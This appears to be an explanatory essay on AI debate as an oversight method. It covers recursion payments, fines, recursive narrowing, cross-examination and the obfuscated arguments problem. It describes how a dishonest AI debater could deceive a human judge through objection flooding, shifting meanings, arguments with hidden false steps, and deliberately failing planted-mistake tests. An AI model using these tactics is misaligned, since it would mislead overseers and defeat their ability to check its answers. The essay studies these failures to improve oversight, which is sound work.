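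Their remedy was the recursion payment, in which a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose the next subject of the debate. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to give up the points. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, it chooses the next subject. If both are, a random draw decides which of them chooses.

Suppose that a win is worth 1 and the payment is *c*. A debater has a probability *w* of winning if the debate stops now, and *p* if it continues on the subject of its choice. Looking only one round ahead, it should pay if

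*p* − *w* > *c*

Suppose a win is worth 1 and the critic pays 0.05 each time it presses an objection. A critic that would certainly lose if the debate stopped should press any objection with more than a 5% chance of success, but not one that fools the manager only 2% of the time. A critic that keeps returning to the same question will have paid the full value of a win after twenty payments.

Payments therefore discourage hopeless objections and endless repetition, but not persuasive falsehoods. A critic that expects to fool the judge 60% of the time will still pay 0.05 to press one. Listing objections also remains free, since the critic pays only for the one it presses.

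In an online discussion, a supporter of payments explained how they should work against circular arguments, in which a claim ultimately rests on itself. By default, the judge trusts only claims that both debaters agree on. An honest debater with a good argument for a disputed claim pays to continue until the debate reaches something the judge can verify. A debater with a circular argument never reaches anything the judge can verify, so it either stops paying and the judge ignores the claim, or keeps paying until it loses.

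Under this default, the critic can dispute every claim without paying, while the defender must pay to establish a disputed claim. However many claims the critic disputes, the defender pays at most once per round, because the debate follows only one path. In a five-round debate at 0.05 per payment, an honest defender would lose at most 0.25. If the payment were much higher, the defender might lose less by abandoning a correct answer than by proving it.

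In a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Elasky recommended using payments to counter critics that save their attack for the last speech. If the critic ends with an outrageous claim, the defender can pay for another round and explain what is wrong with it. The post recommended a rule from policy debate that bans new arguments in the closing speeches. Elasky suggested a similar rule for debates without a tree of claims, under which a debater must make each argument in its first speech or in direct reply to something new. The critic would then have to reveal its objection while the defender could still answer it.

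Barnes and Christiano don't report how often honest debaters won with and without payments, so it is unclear how large a payment would need to be, or whether a trained critic would find a way around it.

### Fining the critic for spurious objections

A recursion payment is the same whether the objection is true or false. The July researchers suggested a large penalty for the critic if the defender could identify its critique as spurious. They had not tried this, and they were unsure whether such patches would produce a robust set of rules or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

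Somebody has to establish that a critique is spurious. The defender can't have the final say, because it would gain by calling every critique spurious, even the true ones. If the judge decides, she has to answer much the same question the critic has already confused her about. The July judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on, so it would probably have fined the critic less and less. It might also have fined honest critics whose explanations it couldn't follow.

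In the July experiment, the researchers knew the right answers, so a program could have penalized the critic whenever it condemned a correct solution. But anyone who has the answers can reward the defender directly for correct solutions. Such a penalty would be useful mainly if a critic that learned honesty on those problems stayed honest on problems without an answer key. The same limitation applies to a game that Elasky and colleagues plan to use in training. When the two sides agree in that game, both lose if they are wrong, and otherwise neither gains or loses.

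A fine imposed by the judge can still help if she recognizes real flaws more often than she falls for false ones. Suppose the critic gains 1 if she upholds its objection, pays a fine *k* if she rejects it, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If she upholds the objection with probability *p*, the critic should speak only if

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

In the earlier invented example, the manager recognizes a real flaw half the time and falls for a false objection 2% of the time. Any fine between about 0.02 and 1 would deter the dishonest critic but not the honest one, and a fine above 1 would deter both. If training then produced a false objection that fooled her 60% of the time, any fine high enough to deter it would also deter the honest critic. A large penalty, which the July researchers suggested, is therefore safe only with a judge who seldom rejects true objections.

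Demski's proposal in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* penalizes either debater for losing an exchange. The debaters take turns, and after each turn the judge asks whether the new statement would defeat the previous one if nobody answered it. If so, the speaker gains one point and the opponent loses two. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets nothing for that turn. The debate stops at random, or when neither side has anything to add.

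The loss has to be larger than the gain because the debate might end before the opponent can answer. If it ends with probability *q* after a lie, and the opponent otherwise refutes the lie, then the liar can expect

1 − *L*(1 − *q*)

points, where *L* is the loss from being refuted. With a loss of one point this equals *q*, so lying always pays a little. With a loss of two points it is 2*q* − 1, which is negative as long as the debate is more likely to continue than to stop. A debater without a true reply then does better to concede. Elasky likewise observed that conceding makes no sense in the July game unless the rules reward it.

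An honest defender can still end with a negative score. Suppose the critic falsely says that the backup won't restore, and the manager is convinced. The critic gains one point and the defender loses two. The defender then explains how the engineers have tested the backup and gains one point, while the critic loses two. Each side ends the exchange at minus one.

Demski recognized that a debater who doubts its opponent's honesty may reasonably resign early to avoid further losses. A critic that could always find another convincing falsehood could therefore make an honest defender resign. He later added that if a dishonest player could argue forever, the judge couldn't tell honest play from dishonest play anyway. He conceded that he had not given much of an argument for preferring his scoring to a zero-sum game.

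Honest critics might also hold back. Demski quotes a warning from another researcher, Vojtech Kovarik, about a rule that penalizes both debaters when a debate ends inconclusively. Kovarik imagines a critic that notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the critic's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The critic speaks up if confusion leads to a draw, but does better to keep quiet if it means that both sides lose. The order that reaches a late server is a flaw of this kind, and a critic that noticed it might let the plan go through under such a rule.

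## Can a dispute be settled by narrowing it round after round?

When a critic must choose one objection, the operations manager has only one argument to judge, but she may still find it too hard. Recursive debate repeats the narrowing, making one disputed claim the whole subject of the next round, until the debaters disagree about something she can check herself. A long list of objections then gains the critic very little. The method works only if the defender can support every claim the critic might dispute and the manager can tell what the claims mean.

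### Counting primes

Barnes and colleagues illustrate recursive debate with prime numbers, whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. A dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20. The honest debater objects that there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19).

To support the total of nine, the liar has to offer smaller claims that add up to it, and at least one of them must be false. One is that there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are four, and this disagreement becomes the subject of the second round. To support the five, the liar claims that two of them are in the range from 6 to 10. The honest debater objects that only one is. In the third round neither side has anything to add, so the judge checks just the five numbers from 6 to 10, sees that 7 is the only prime, and decides the whole debate for the honest debater.

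The rules also set a depth limit, the number of times the debate may still narrow. It falls by one with each new round, and when it reaches zero the judge has to decide.

In this example the defender is lying and the critic is honest. Narrowing should also protect a defender who is right. Suppose the defender correctly says that there are eight primes up to 20, four up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The critic objects that 9 and 15 are prime, that 2 can't be prime because it is even, and that the defender has counted 11 twice. Only one objection goes forward, say the one about 15, so the critic has to argue that there are five primes from 11 to 20.

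The defender replies that there are two primes from 11 to 15 and two from 16 to 20. The critic disputes the count up to 15, and the defender divides it again, into two from 11 to 13 and none from 14 to 15. The critic now has to insist that 15 is prime. The judge can see that 15 is three times five, and she never has to think about the other objections.

### One path through 1,024 claims

Under the 2020 rules, an argument consists of at most four supporting claims. If each of those needs four claims of its own, and so on for five levels, the lowest level contains

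4⁵ = 1,024

claims. Writing out the whole case would take 341 separate arguments. At 250 characters each, that is roughly 15,000 words. The judge reads only five rounds, each with two arguments and two lists of objections, which comes to about 900 words at most.

A critic that objects to all four claims in each of five rounds raises twenty objections, but the defender has to argue about only five. Even if the critic could object to all 1,024 claims at the bottom, the defender would still argue about only five. The length of the debate depends on how many levels the argument has, and extra objections don't add levels.

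Irving and colleagues argue that one path is evidence about the others if strong opponents choose it. They compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play a single game of Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

As with the fifty false objections earlier, though, a critic that can foresee the judge's mistakes benefits from having many claims to choose from. If she would misjudge one lowest-level claim in a thousand, independently of the others, a correct answer fails in 0.1% of debates when the path is random, but in about 64% (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) when such a critic chooses it. Reducing that to 10% would require her to misjudge no more than about one claim in 9,700. She may be that accurate on claims like "15 is three times five", and the critic would have to foresee her mistake from five rounds away.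 But narrowing protects the defender only if the lowest-level claims are easy to judge.

### What the honest defender has to know

The defender must know how to win on every path the critic might choose, though it doesn't have to write out 1,024 claims in advance. If the critic disputes that the row-by-row comparison would reveal a missing record, the defender of the migration plan must explain how the comparison treats rows that change while it is running. If the critic disputes that explanation, the defender needs another to support it.

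Being right is therefore not enough to settle the dispute. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert may trust a conclusion because of long experience and a feel for the subject. An engineer who has moved two hundred databases may know that this plan will work but be unable to break that knowledge into steps for a manager.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, stated the requirement more exactly in the discussion under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. There must be a tree of claims for the correct answer in which the judge can check every claim at the bottom, and every higher claim if she assumes the ones directly beneath it are true. He calls this the weak form of the factored cognition hypothesis. In the strong form, the judge could also find the tree herself. Debate needs only the weak form because the debaters find the tree, though they must be capable enough to do so.

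A judge can sometimes assess the final claim without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which one side says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The dispute might narrow to whether a "free functor" is unique, given that it is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor" and that both of those are unique. A judge who doesn't know these terms can still see that the conclusion follows.

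Some disputes won't become simple enough for the judge to decide before the debate reaches its depth limit. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits this and can justify it. For example, if a debate about a board game allows 100 moves, one side can say that the game will take longer than that to decide, and then prove it by holding out for 100 moves. If debaters didn't have to prove this, they could avoid any question by pleading ignorance.

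### How much can a limited judge settle?

Irving and colleagues' theorem about PSPACE, mentioned earlier, describes how far narrowing could go in principle. The judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can settle only questions it can answer in that time. If one AI system shows it an answer, it can also settle questions whose answers it can check in that time. With two debaters and a polynomial number of rounds, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, including some with astronomically many things to check.

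In the prime-counting example, the defender states how many of the roughly one million numbers up to 2²⁰ are prime, and how many of those primes fall in the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the critic says which. The defender then divides that half in the same way, and after twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge has only had to add, subtract and check whether that one number is prime. A debate over the roughly 10³⁰ numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take a hundred rounds.

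The same method works for a long simulation. The defender states the result at the midpoint and at the end, the critic says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

Both debaters need enormous computing power to play this way. An honest defender has to know the exact number of primes in whichever range comes up, and an honest critic has to know which count is false. The theorem assumes that both have unlimited power, and Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that with ordinary debaters, the judge can trust only what the debaters could have verified with their own resources. In the formal version, this leaves a much smaller class, MA, which roughly covers claims with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full.

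Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. In one of their protocols, the defender writes out every step of a calculation by a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates. The critic may point to one gate as faulty. The judge reads the critic's pointer, the value the defender gave for that gate, and the gate's two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates this takes

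log₂ *s* + 3

bits, or 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates.

A dishonest critic can choose only one of the million gates to dispute, and if the calculation is correct, the judge will find that gate correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that something similar holds for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. The amount the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misreads a bit. A gate also leaves nothing to interpret, since its inputs determine its output.

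Outside mathematics, the evidence for narrowing is informal. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people looked at a picture of a cat or a dog and argued about it before a judge who couldn't see it. Each debater could reveal one pixel. In a hypothetical debate, the honest debater says that a spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the surrounding rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a pixel that one of them can reveal. The honest side usually won in casual play, but the researchers left formal experiments for later.

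### The iceberg

Recursive debate also assumes that a statement means the same thing in every round. When Barnes and colleagues tried it on physics questions, the meaning often changed between rounds. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

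"The iceberg" could mean the ice together with its air, or only the ice, and neither meaning supports the whole argument. More of the ice ends up under water, so the ice itself displaces more water. But the air no longer displaces any, so the total displacement stays the same and nothing spills.

However, each round examines only one step. If the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, the liar can say it meant the ice alone. If the honest debater disputes that the water would spill, the liar can say it meant the ice and the air. Either defence works if the judge looks at that step by itself, and the rules tell her to concentrate on the last round. She can't just punish vagueness, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will also be vague.

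A critic can do the same to a sound migration plan, since it has to support its objection with claims. Suppose it says the two databases will differ after the copying, so records will be lost. They may well differ for a few minutes until the new database catches up, which is harmless. It would be serious if they still differed when the engineers compared them, but they won't. The critic can defend its claim by pointing to the harmless, temporary difference, and still conclude that records will be lost as if it had shown the serious one.

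### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes and colleagues propose cross-examination as a remedy. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy has no record of the debate after that statement, so it can't work out which meaning would now be convenient.

The defender of the migration plan could ask the critic's saved copy when the databases will differ. If the answer is "for a few minutes", the defender accepts the claim and disputes the conclusion, but if it is "when the engineers compare them", the defender disputes the claim itself. If different copies give different answers, the defender can show the judge the contradiction. So the critic must choose a meaning before it knows which step the defender will attack, much as it would if it had written out its whole argument at the start.

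In the debate about primes, the honest debater also used cross-examination, asking what "between 5 and 10" meant before objecting. The liar answered "greater than 5 and at most 10", which leaves only 7. If the liar had included 5, the range really would have contained two primes. But its total of five primes presumably also relied on there being three primes up to 5, so it would have counted 5 twice, and the honest debater could have attacked the sum instead.

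Under the rules, a question and its answer, each up to 200 characters, take the place of an argument. The judge doesn't see the questioning, only the exchange that a debater chooses to quote. If a copy of the debater refuses to say whether a claim is true, the opponent can quote the refusal as soon as the debater tries to rely on that claim. Barnes and colleagues found the method promising in several practical examples, but thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

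In theory, saved copies extend the range of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are too long for the judge to read. The debaters can ask the copies about small pieces of such a solution and catch any that contradict each other. This result also requires debaters with unlimited computing power.

A dishonest critic can also cross-examine. The rules let a debater ask its question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest defender's copy gives a clumsy answer 5% of the time (an invented figure), the critic has about a 40% chance of getting at least one in ten tries. This brings back a little of the objection flooding problem, because the critic can ask many questions and show the judge only the worst reply.

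Barnes and colleagues also expected strange behaviour in training. A dishonest debater does best when its saved copies all give the same answer but its opponent, a copy of the same model, can't predict that answer. They suspected that this game has no stable solution.

People can't be copied, so in human debates a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate might answer instead. A commenter suggested that a team should lose if its two teammates answered a yes-or-no question differently. The commenter also noticed that an opponent could ask something so obscure that even two honest teammates might disagree.

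### What the judge makes of silence

When the debate ends, the judge decides mainly on the last round. If the debate stopped before the depth limit, she also has to draw conclusions from what the debaters left undisputed. She treats conceded objections as probably valid, and she assumes that the remaining claims have no obvious objection that she would probably have accepted. A critic's silence about a claim therefore counts in the claim's favour, because a critic that saw a flaw could have raised it.

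A critic has a reason to object to everything, since any claim it leaves unchallenged gains credibility. The defender can still challenge each objection with a single word. But Barnes and colleagues admitted that they didn't know how the judge should treat silence. How she should interpret it depends on when debaters choose to speak up, which depends on how they expect her to interpret it.

In the last permitted round, both debaters can still list 250 characters of objections, but neither can answer the other's, and no further round will examine them. A critic could therefore leave the judge with ten short, unanswered objections when she decides. By then they should all concern one narrow point, such as whether the plan converts time zones, which she may be able to check herself. If she can't, she still faces a small flood of objections.

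### Could a critic go on replying for ever?

Narrowing helps an honest defender only if the critic eventually runs out of convincing things to say. In a long exchange under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski and Rohin Shah argued about whether the critic would run out.

Demski assumed that every bad argument has a flaw that somebody can explain to the judge. But he suspected that good arguments might also have convincing but false replies. The critic says something false, the defender refutes it, and the critic finds another falsehood that seems to refute the refutation. If the verdict goes to whoever speaks last, a critic that should lose has an even chance of winning, so it has an incentive to keep objecting.

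Shah answered with a strategy in which the honest player states the correct answer and the smaller claims that support it. The opponent must dispute one of those claims or concede, and each dispute moves the debate one step down the tree of claims. The tree is finite, so the debate eventually reaches a claim that the judge can verify, and the honest player wins. The argument assumes that the judge never accepts a false answer when the smaller claims she has been given are true, and that the opponent disputes the honest player's claims instead of changing the subject. If the number of rounds is limited, the tree must also be shallow enough for the debate to reach the bottom, and Shah doubted that every question has such a tree.

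Shah added that if every honest argument had a convincing false reply, no scoring rule could reliably favour honesty. The judge would believe each statement, whichever player made it, until the opponent made the next one. Debate therefore needs at least some true claims that nobody can convincingly deny. "15 is three times five" is probably one. It is less clear that narrowing a dispute over "a week of keeping the databases in sync is long enough" would ever lead to one.

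Demski agreed with the reasoning but didn't want to assume that such claims exist, because a sufficiently intelligent opponent might talk a person out of anything. He preferred to assume that convincing lies exist but are harder to find than true replies, so that a model in training might settle into honesty before it learned to lie well. He recognized that this would be hard to show, and said spelling it out had made him somewhat less confident in debate.

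He also doubted that the opponent would cooperate with the narrowing. In his example, the honest player says that 2 + 2 = 4 because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The opponent disputes none of these steps but argues that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If the honest player disputes 2 + 3 = 6, the opponent can derive it from 2 + 4 = 7, and so on without end. The debate is now about the opponent's argument, which never reaches a claim where the contradiction shows.

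Shah preferred rules that make each side dispute the other's claims. Demski pointed out that the 2020 rules don't guarantee this, because a dishonest player can steer the debate towards the objections to its own argument. Shah suggested following both arguments in parallel, which would only double the work. Another participant thought a depth limit would help, since an answer whose supporting argument ends within the limit should beat one whose argument never ends. The honest player would have a problem only if its own argument was also too long.

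Shah thought that a player who couldn't dispute any of the opponent's claims would at least look weak. Demski replied that such a player could tell the judge that the opponent's argument was a complicated web with a contradiction hidden in it, and that failing to name the faulty step did not mean admitting the argument was sound.

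## What if the critic says there is a flaw but cannot say where?

A critic that can't fault any particular step of a correct answer can still say that one of the steps must be wrong, as Demski suggested to Shah. The judge can't automatically dismiss this complaint, because an honest critic sometimes has to make the same one about a wrong answer. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no remedy for it.

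### A false conclusion with a hidden error

Both debaters know the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is false, perhaps because they have seen many similar cases. But the argument has many steps, only a few are wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Finding those primes is thought to be far beyond any existing computer. Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a test that shows it does, without finding them, and then proves the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that no prime factor is smaller than *X* and that none is larger.

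At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could always tell whether there was a factor below *X* could find the smaller prime by halving the range about a thousand times. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which the liar divides the whole range into many intervals and claims that none of them contains a prime factor. The claim is false for at most two intervals, and the critic can check only one interval at a time.

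Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that the judge's task is usually harder than in this example. Here, the honest debater may be able to convince her that checking the proof of the test is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, she can take that as a sign that there isn't one, whereas failure to find a prime factor is very little evidence that none exists. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about questions where the honest and dishonest arguments look alike.

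### Four steps, one of them false

In formal logic, a debater can construct such an argument for any false statement *F*. It picks a statement *A* that seems to both debaters as likely to be true as false. It then claims that *A* is true, and that if *A* is true, *F* is true. An "if … then" claim in logic is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since *F* is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, but the debaters can't tell which without finding out whether *A* is true.

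The debater then supports each claim with two more, using two further uncertain statements, *B* and *C*:

1. If *B*, then *A*.
2. If step 1 is true, then *A*.
3. If *C*, then (if *A*, then *F*).
4. If step 3 is true, then (if *A*, then *F*).

Steps 1 and 2 together prove *A*, and steps 3 and 4 together prove that *A* implies *F*. The reasoning is valid, so the error has to be in one of the four steps.

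| Is *A* true? | Is the other statement true? | False step |
|---|---|---|
| No | *B* is true | 1 |
| No | *B* is false | 2 |
| Yes | *C* is true | 3 |
| Yes | *C* is false | 4 |

If *A*, *B* and *C* are independent, each step has a 25% chance of being the false one. The debater can support each of the four steps in the same way, doubling the number of steps at every level. After ten levels the argument has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, and exactly one is false.

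The method for ordinary language is looser. The debater picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help prove the answer. The debater then argues for that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough useful falsehoods to prove almost anything.

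### What happened in the physics debates

Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published examples about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, each drawn as a tree of claims. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every claim, and at the early branches it wasn't clear which half of the tree contained it. A commenter noticed that in the ball problem, the honest debater assigned the probabilities you would expect from someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

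The honest arguments were also long. Two argument trees had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument filled in. The debaters barely disagreed about the claims left for the judge to decide. At most, one gave a probability of about 100% and the other 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. In one argument about icebergs, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had examined a particular claim, because the debater hadn't prepared good support for it.

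The team did not run a systematic experiment or measure how often an equally capable opponent would find the flaw. When the commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had written several of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a debater could become good at them with practice. She was pessimistic, but didn't think the work should necessarily convince others.

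Irving and others had raised the underlying worry years before, when they pointed out that the best move in a debate might require more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano later observed that people could often create this situation using ordinary language, which suggests that a model in training could learn to do it too.

### The same complaint against a correct answer

Now suppose the database migration plan is sound. The defender knows this from experience that the operations manager can't inspect, so it gives her a 1,000-step argument that fails if any step is wrong. The critic finds nothing wrong with any step, so it says that there must be a mistake somewhere but that the argument is too long for it to find the mistake.

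Barnes gave Filan a similar example, in which a debater says it knows of a mistake in the proof behind the test for prime factors but can't locate it. The excuse sounds weak there because the proof is short, but it may sound reasonable when the argument has 1,000 steps about databases.

The critic's complaint takes one sentence but casts doubt on every step of the argument. If the argument has 1,000 steps and the defender needs 100 words to justify each, a full answer would take 100,000 words. The defender also can't catch the critic in a false statement about a particular step, because the critic hasn't made one.

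The manager could check some of the steps herself. If one of the 1,000 is false and she checks 20 at random, she finds it 2% of the time. If the argument is honest, she finds nothing. The most likely result is therefore the same in both cases. Suppose she begins by thinking that an honest argument and an obfuscated one are equally likely. After 20 checks without an error, Bayes' rule gives

P(obfuscated | no error found) = (0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.495

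so her suspicion has fallen from 50% to 49.5%. To have a 90% chance of finding the false step, she would have to check 900 of them.

It doesn't help her much that each step looks plausible. If each step of an honest argument is 99.9% likely to be right, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

On these figures, the critic is justified in saying that the argument probably contains a mistake, even if it doesn't. For the whole argument to be 90% likely to be right, each step would have to be about 99.99% likely to be right. The debate could depend on whether one step in 1,000 or one in 10,000 is wrong, and the manager can't tell the difference by reading a few steps. Barnes and Christiano note that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

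If the manager requires the critic to name the faulty step, she won't reject the sound plan over this complaint. But she gives up soundness, because she also won't reject a bad plan backed by an obfuscated argument, where even an honest critic can't name the step. If she instead rejects any long argument that a critic calls flawed, she gives up completeness, because she rejects the sound plan along with the bad one.

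The judge could do better if she knew how easy it would be to find a mistake. If the critic would almost certainly have found any mistake, its failure to find one is good evidence for the plan. Barnes and Christiano say the two cases are indistinguishable only when the honest debater can't convince the judge that a mistake would be easy to find. That claim may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true, or may know it only from having seen many examples, which is again experience the judge can't inspect.

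### How obfuscation differs from flooding

A flooded defender lacks only the space to respond, but a debater facing an obfuscated argument may not know which step to attack, even with plenty of space.

| | Objection flooding | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| What runs short? | Words and the judge's attention | The debaters' computation |
| Who knows where the error is? | The defender knows what is wrong with each objection | Neither debater |
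| Does standing on one objection help? | Yes, unless the judge would believe that objection | No, because one objection can rest on an obfuscated argument |
| Does narrowing the dispute help? | Yes, if the final claim is easy to judge | Very little, because the honest side has to guess which claim to dispute |

Recursive debate relies on the honest debater to dispute a false claim in every round. In the logic example with 1,024 steps, the honest debater has to choose between two claims ten times. If it guesses each time, it reaches the false step in one debate out of 1,024. In the others, the judge examines a true step, which makes the dishonest debater look right.

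Recursion payments don't solve this either. Barnes explained to Filan that they rely on the debaters knowing which mistake is real. An honest debater who is only guessing pays the same amount and usually loses.

### One objection that the defender cannot refute

A critic can combine flooding and obfuscation. Under the 2020 rules, it could list ten objections to the sound migration plan, and the debate would continue on one of them, for example that the switch will lose orders. The critic could support this objection with two claims, each of which rests on two more. The defender knows that the plan won't lose any orders, so at least one claim must be false, but it doesn't know which. The honest debater faced with two claims about the factors of RSA-2048 is in the same position.

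Suppose exactly one of the two claims is false in each round, and the defender has to guess which. After five rounds, it will have picked the false claim every time in one debate out of 32, or about 3%. In the rest, the manager examines a true claim and may well reject the plan. Limiting the critic to one objection spares the defender from answering ten, but it doesn't help the defender refute that objection.

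Letting the defender choose which objection to debate doesn't help if each of the ten rests on its own obfuscated argument, because there is no weak one to pick. Questioning saved copies of the critic may not expose it either. The critic doesn't know which claim is false and doesn't have to change its story, so the copies can give the same answers every time.

None of the experiments described earlier produced this attack. The July critic won with vague condemnation, which is much cruder. To attack a sound migration plan this way, a critic would need many relevant, plausible claims that neither side is sure about. It might not find enough, or the defender might know more about databases than the critic expects.

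### Writing out the whole argument in advance

A reader of the December 2020 post suggested that both debaters first write out their full arguments in language the judge can understand. Each would then read the other's argument and quote short passages from it to show a contradiction or an unsupported statement. If the other side said the statement was supported, it would have to quote the supporting sentences. The reply was that this works, and is close to how the team imagined running debates in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down.

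That may be good enough for the migration plan. If each of the 1,000 steps takes 20 words, the argument is 20,000 words long. The manager doesn't have time to read it, but an AI critic does. If the critic can recognize a false step when it reads one, it can say which step is false, so the manager can ignore a complaint that some unspecified step is wrong.

In the circuit protocol, the judge checks only the step that the critic disputes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* applies the same idea to steps that need human judgment. Its example is an AI system that reviews studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The system must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, which requires a human judgment about each study. The system predicts what a person would say in each case, the critic picks the prediction it thinks is wrong, and a person has to answer only that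 question.

If it is practical for the debaters to go through every step, a debate may not be necessary. Barnes and Christiano point out that both sides could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check them for mistakes.

Writing out the whole argument becomes impractical when it is much longer in the judge's terms than in the AI system's own. Suppose the defender's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and explaining any one of them to the judge takes another 1,000. The full explanation has a million steps. Recursive debate would need only about 2,000, because the defender writes out its own 1,000 steps and then explains the one that the critic disputes. But this works only if the critic knows which step is false. Otherwise the defender has to explain all 1,000, which takes about a million steps.

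Barnes ran into the same difficulty before her team adopted cross-examination. She told Filan that she had considered making debaters write down every claim they would later rely on, but an opponent can ask about too many things for anyone to list all the answers in advance.

Even a complete list doesn't help a critic who can't tell whether an individual step is true. The liar in the RSA-2048 example can write out every interval, and the critic still won't know which one contains a factor.

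### Debating whether the argument is suspicious

Another suggestion in the discussion of the December 2020 post was to debate what kind of argument the opponent had made. The honest debater would say that it was the kind in which nobody could find the flaw, and the judge would decide whether to distrust it. The reply called this the obvious next step but warned that the debater's reasons might be hard to defend. For example, a physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will be messy and another clean, but be unable to justify that feeling to someone who hasn't solved many such problems.

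Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, she might find it fishy if someone avoided a simple argument about energy. In a debate about quantum physics, though, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like, and the manager knows about as little about databases.

An obfuscated argument is long, depends on every step, and doesn't reflect how the debater actually reached its conclusion. An honest argument can have all three features, so these warning signs don't show who is lying. For example, an AI defender that trusts a plan from experience still has to construct a separate explanation for the manager, and a dishonest critic can call that explanation suspicious.

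*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a more objective test. In the RSA-2048 example, the critic multiplies two primes it has chosen to make a similar number. It then asks a fresh copy of the defender whether an interval contains a factor of the new number. If the copy confidently says no but the critic knows the answer is yes, the critic has shown that the defender can't do what it claims. The post calls the critic's secret knowledge a trapdoor.

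The test works only if the critic can create questions that it knows the answers to and that the defender can't tell from real ones. For some problems, creating even one such question is as hard as solving the original problem. When a commenter asked why the copy wouldn't just say "I don't know", one of the researchers replied that they would need a way to show that the two problems were equally difficult, and didn't yet know how.

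An honest defender could use a similar test against a vague critic. The manager might plant a mistake in another 1,000-step migration argument and ask a fresh copy of the critic to find it. If the critic usually finds planted mistakes, its failure to find one in the real argument counts in the plan's favour. But a dishonest critic would benefit from failing the test on purpose, so the manager would have to reward it for each planted mistake it found. The planted mistakes would also have to be as hard to find as real ones.

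### An open problem in 2025

In 2025, researchers still treated obfuscated arguments as an unsolved problem. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from advanced AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They planned to focus on debate more than on similar methods, and listed obfuscated arguments among the priorities for further theory. They wrote that an opponent facing such an argument "can do no better than random guessing". They thought debate would fail at its purpose if honest debaters could not efficiently counter bad-faith arguments.

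*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published the same year, listed the absence of obfuscated arguments as one of its key assumptions and relied on a new protocol that was expected to avoid them.

### Penalizing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) gives the most precise way to debate an argument's character. It replaces the vague question of whether an argument is suspicious with the measurable question of how easily a few mistakes would overturn its conclusion. The defender breaks its claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. The critic can then either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case the defender loses immediately, or choose one of the smaller claims for the next round.

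In one example, an AI system says that most of the papers on a subject support its method. If it claims that two-thirds do when fewer than half do, then at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly counted as support. A critic who picks a paper at random from the claimed two-thirds will find a miscounted one at least a quarter of the time, since 1/6 divided by 2/3 is 1/4. But if the system says that 50 out of 99 papers support its method, a single miscounted paper is enough to make the majority claim false, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it.

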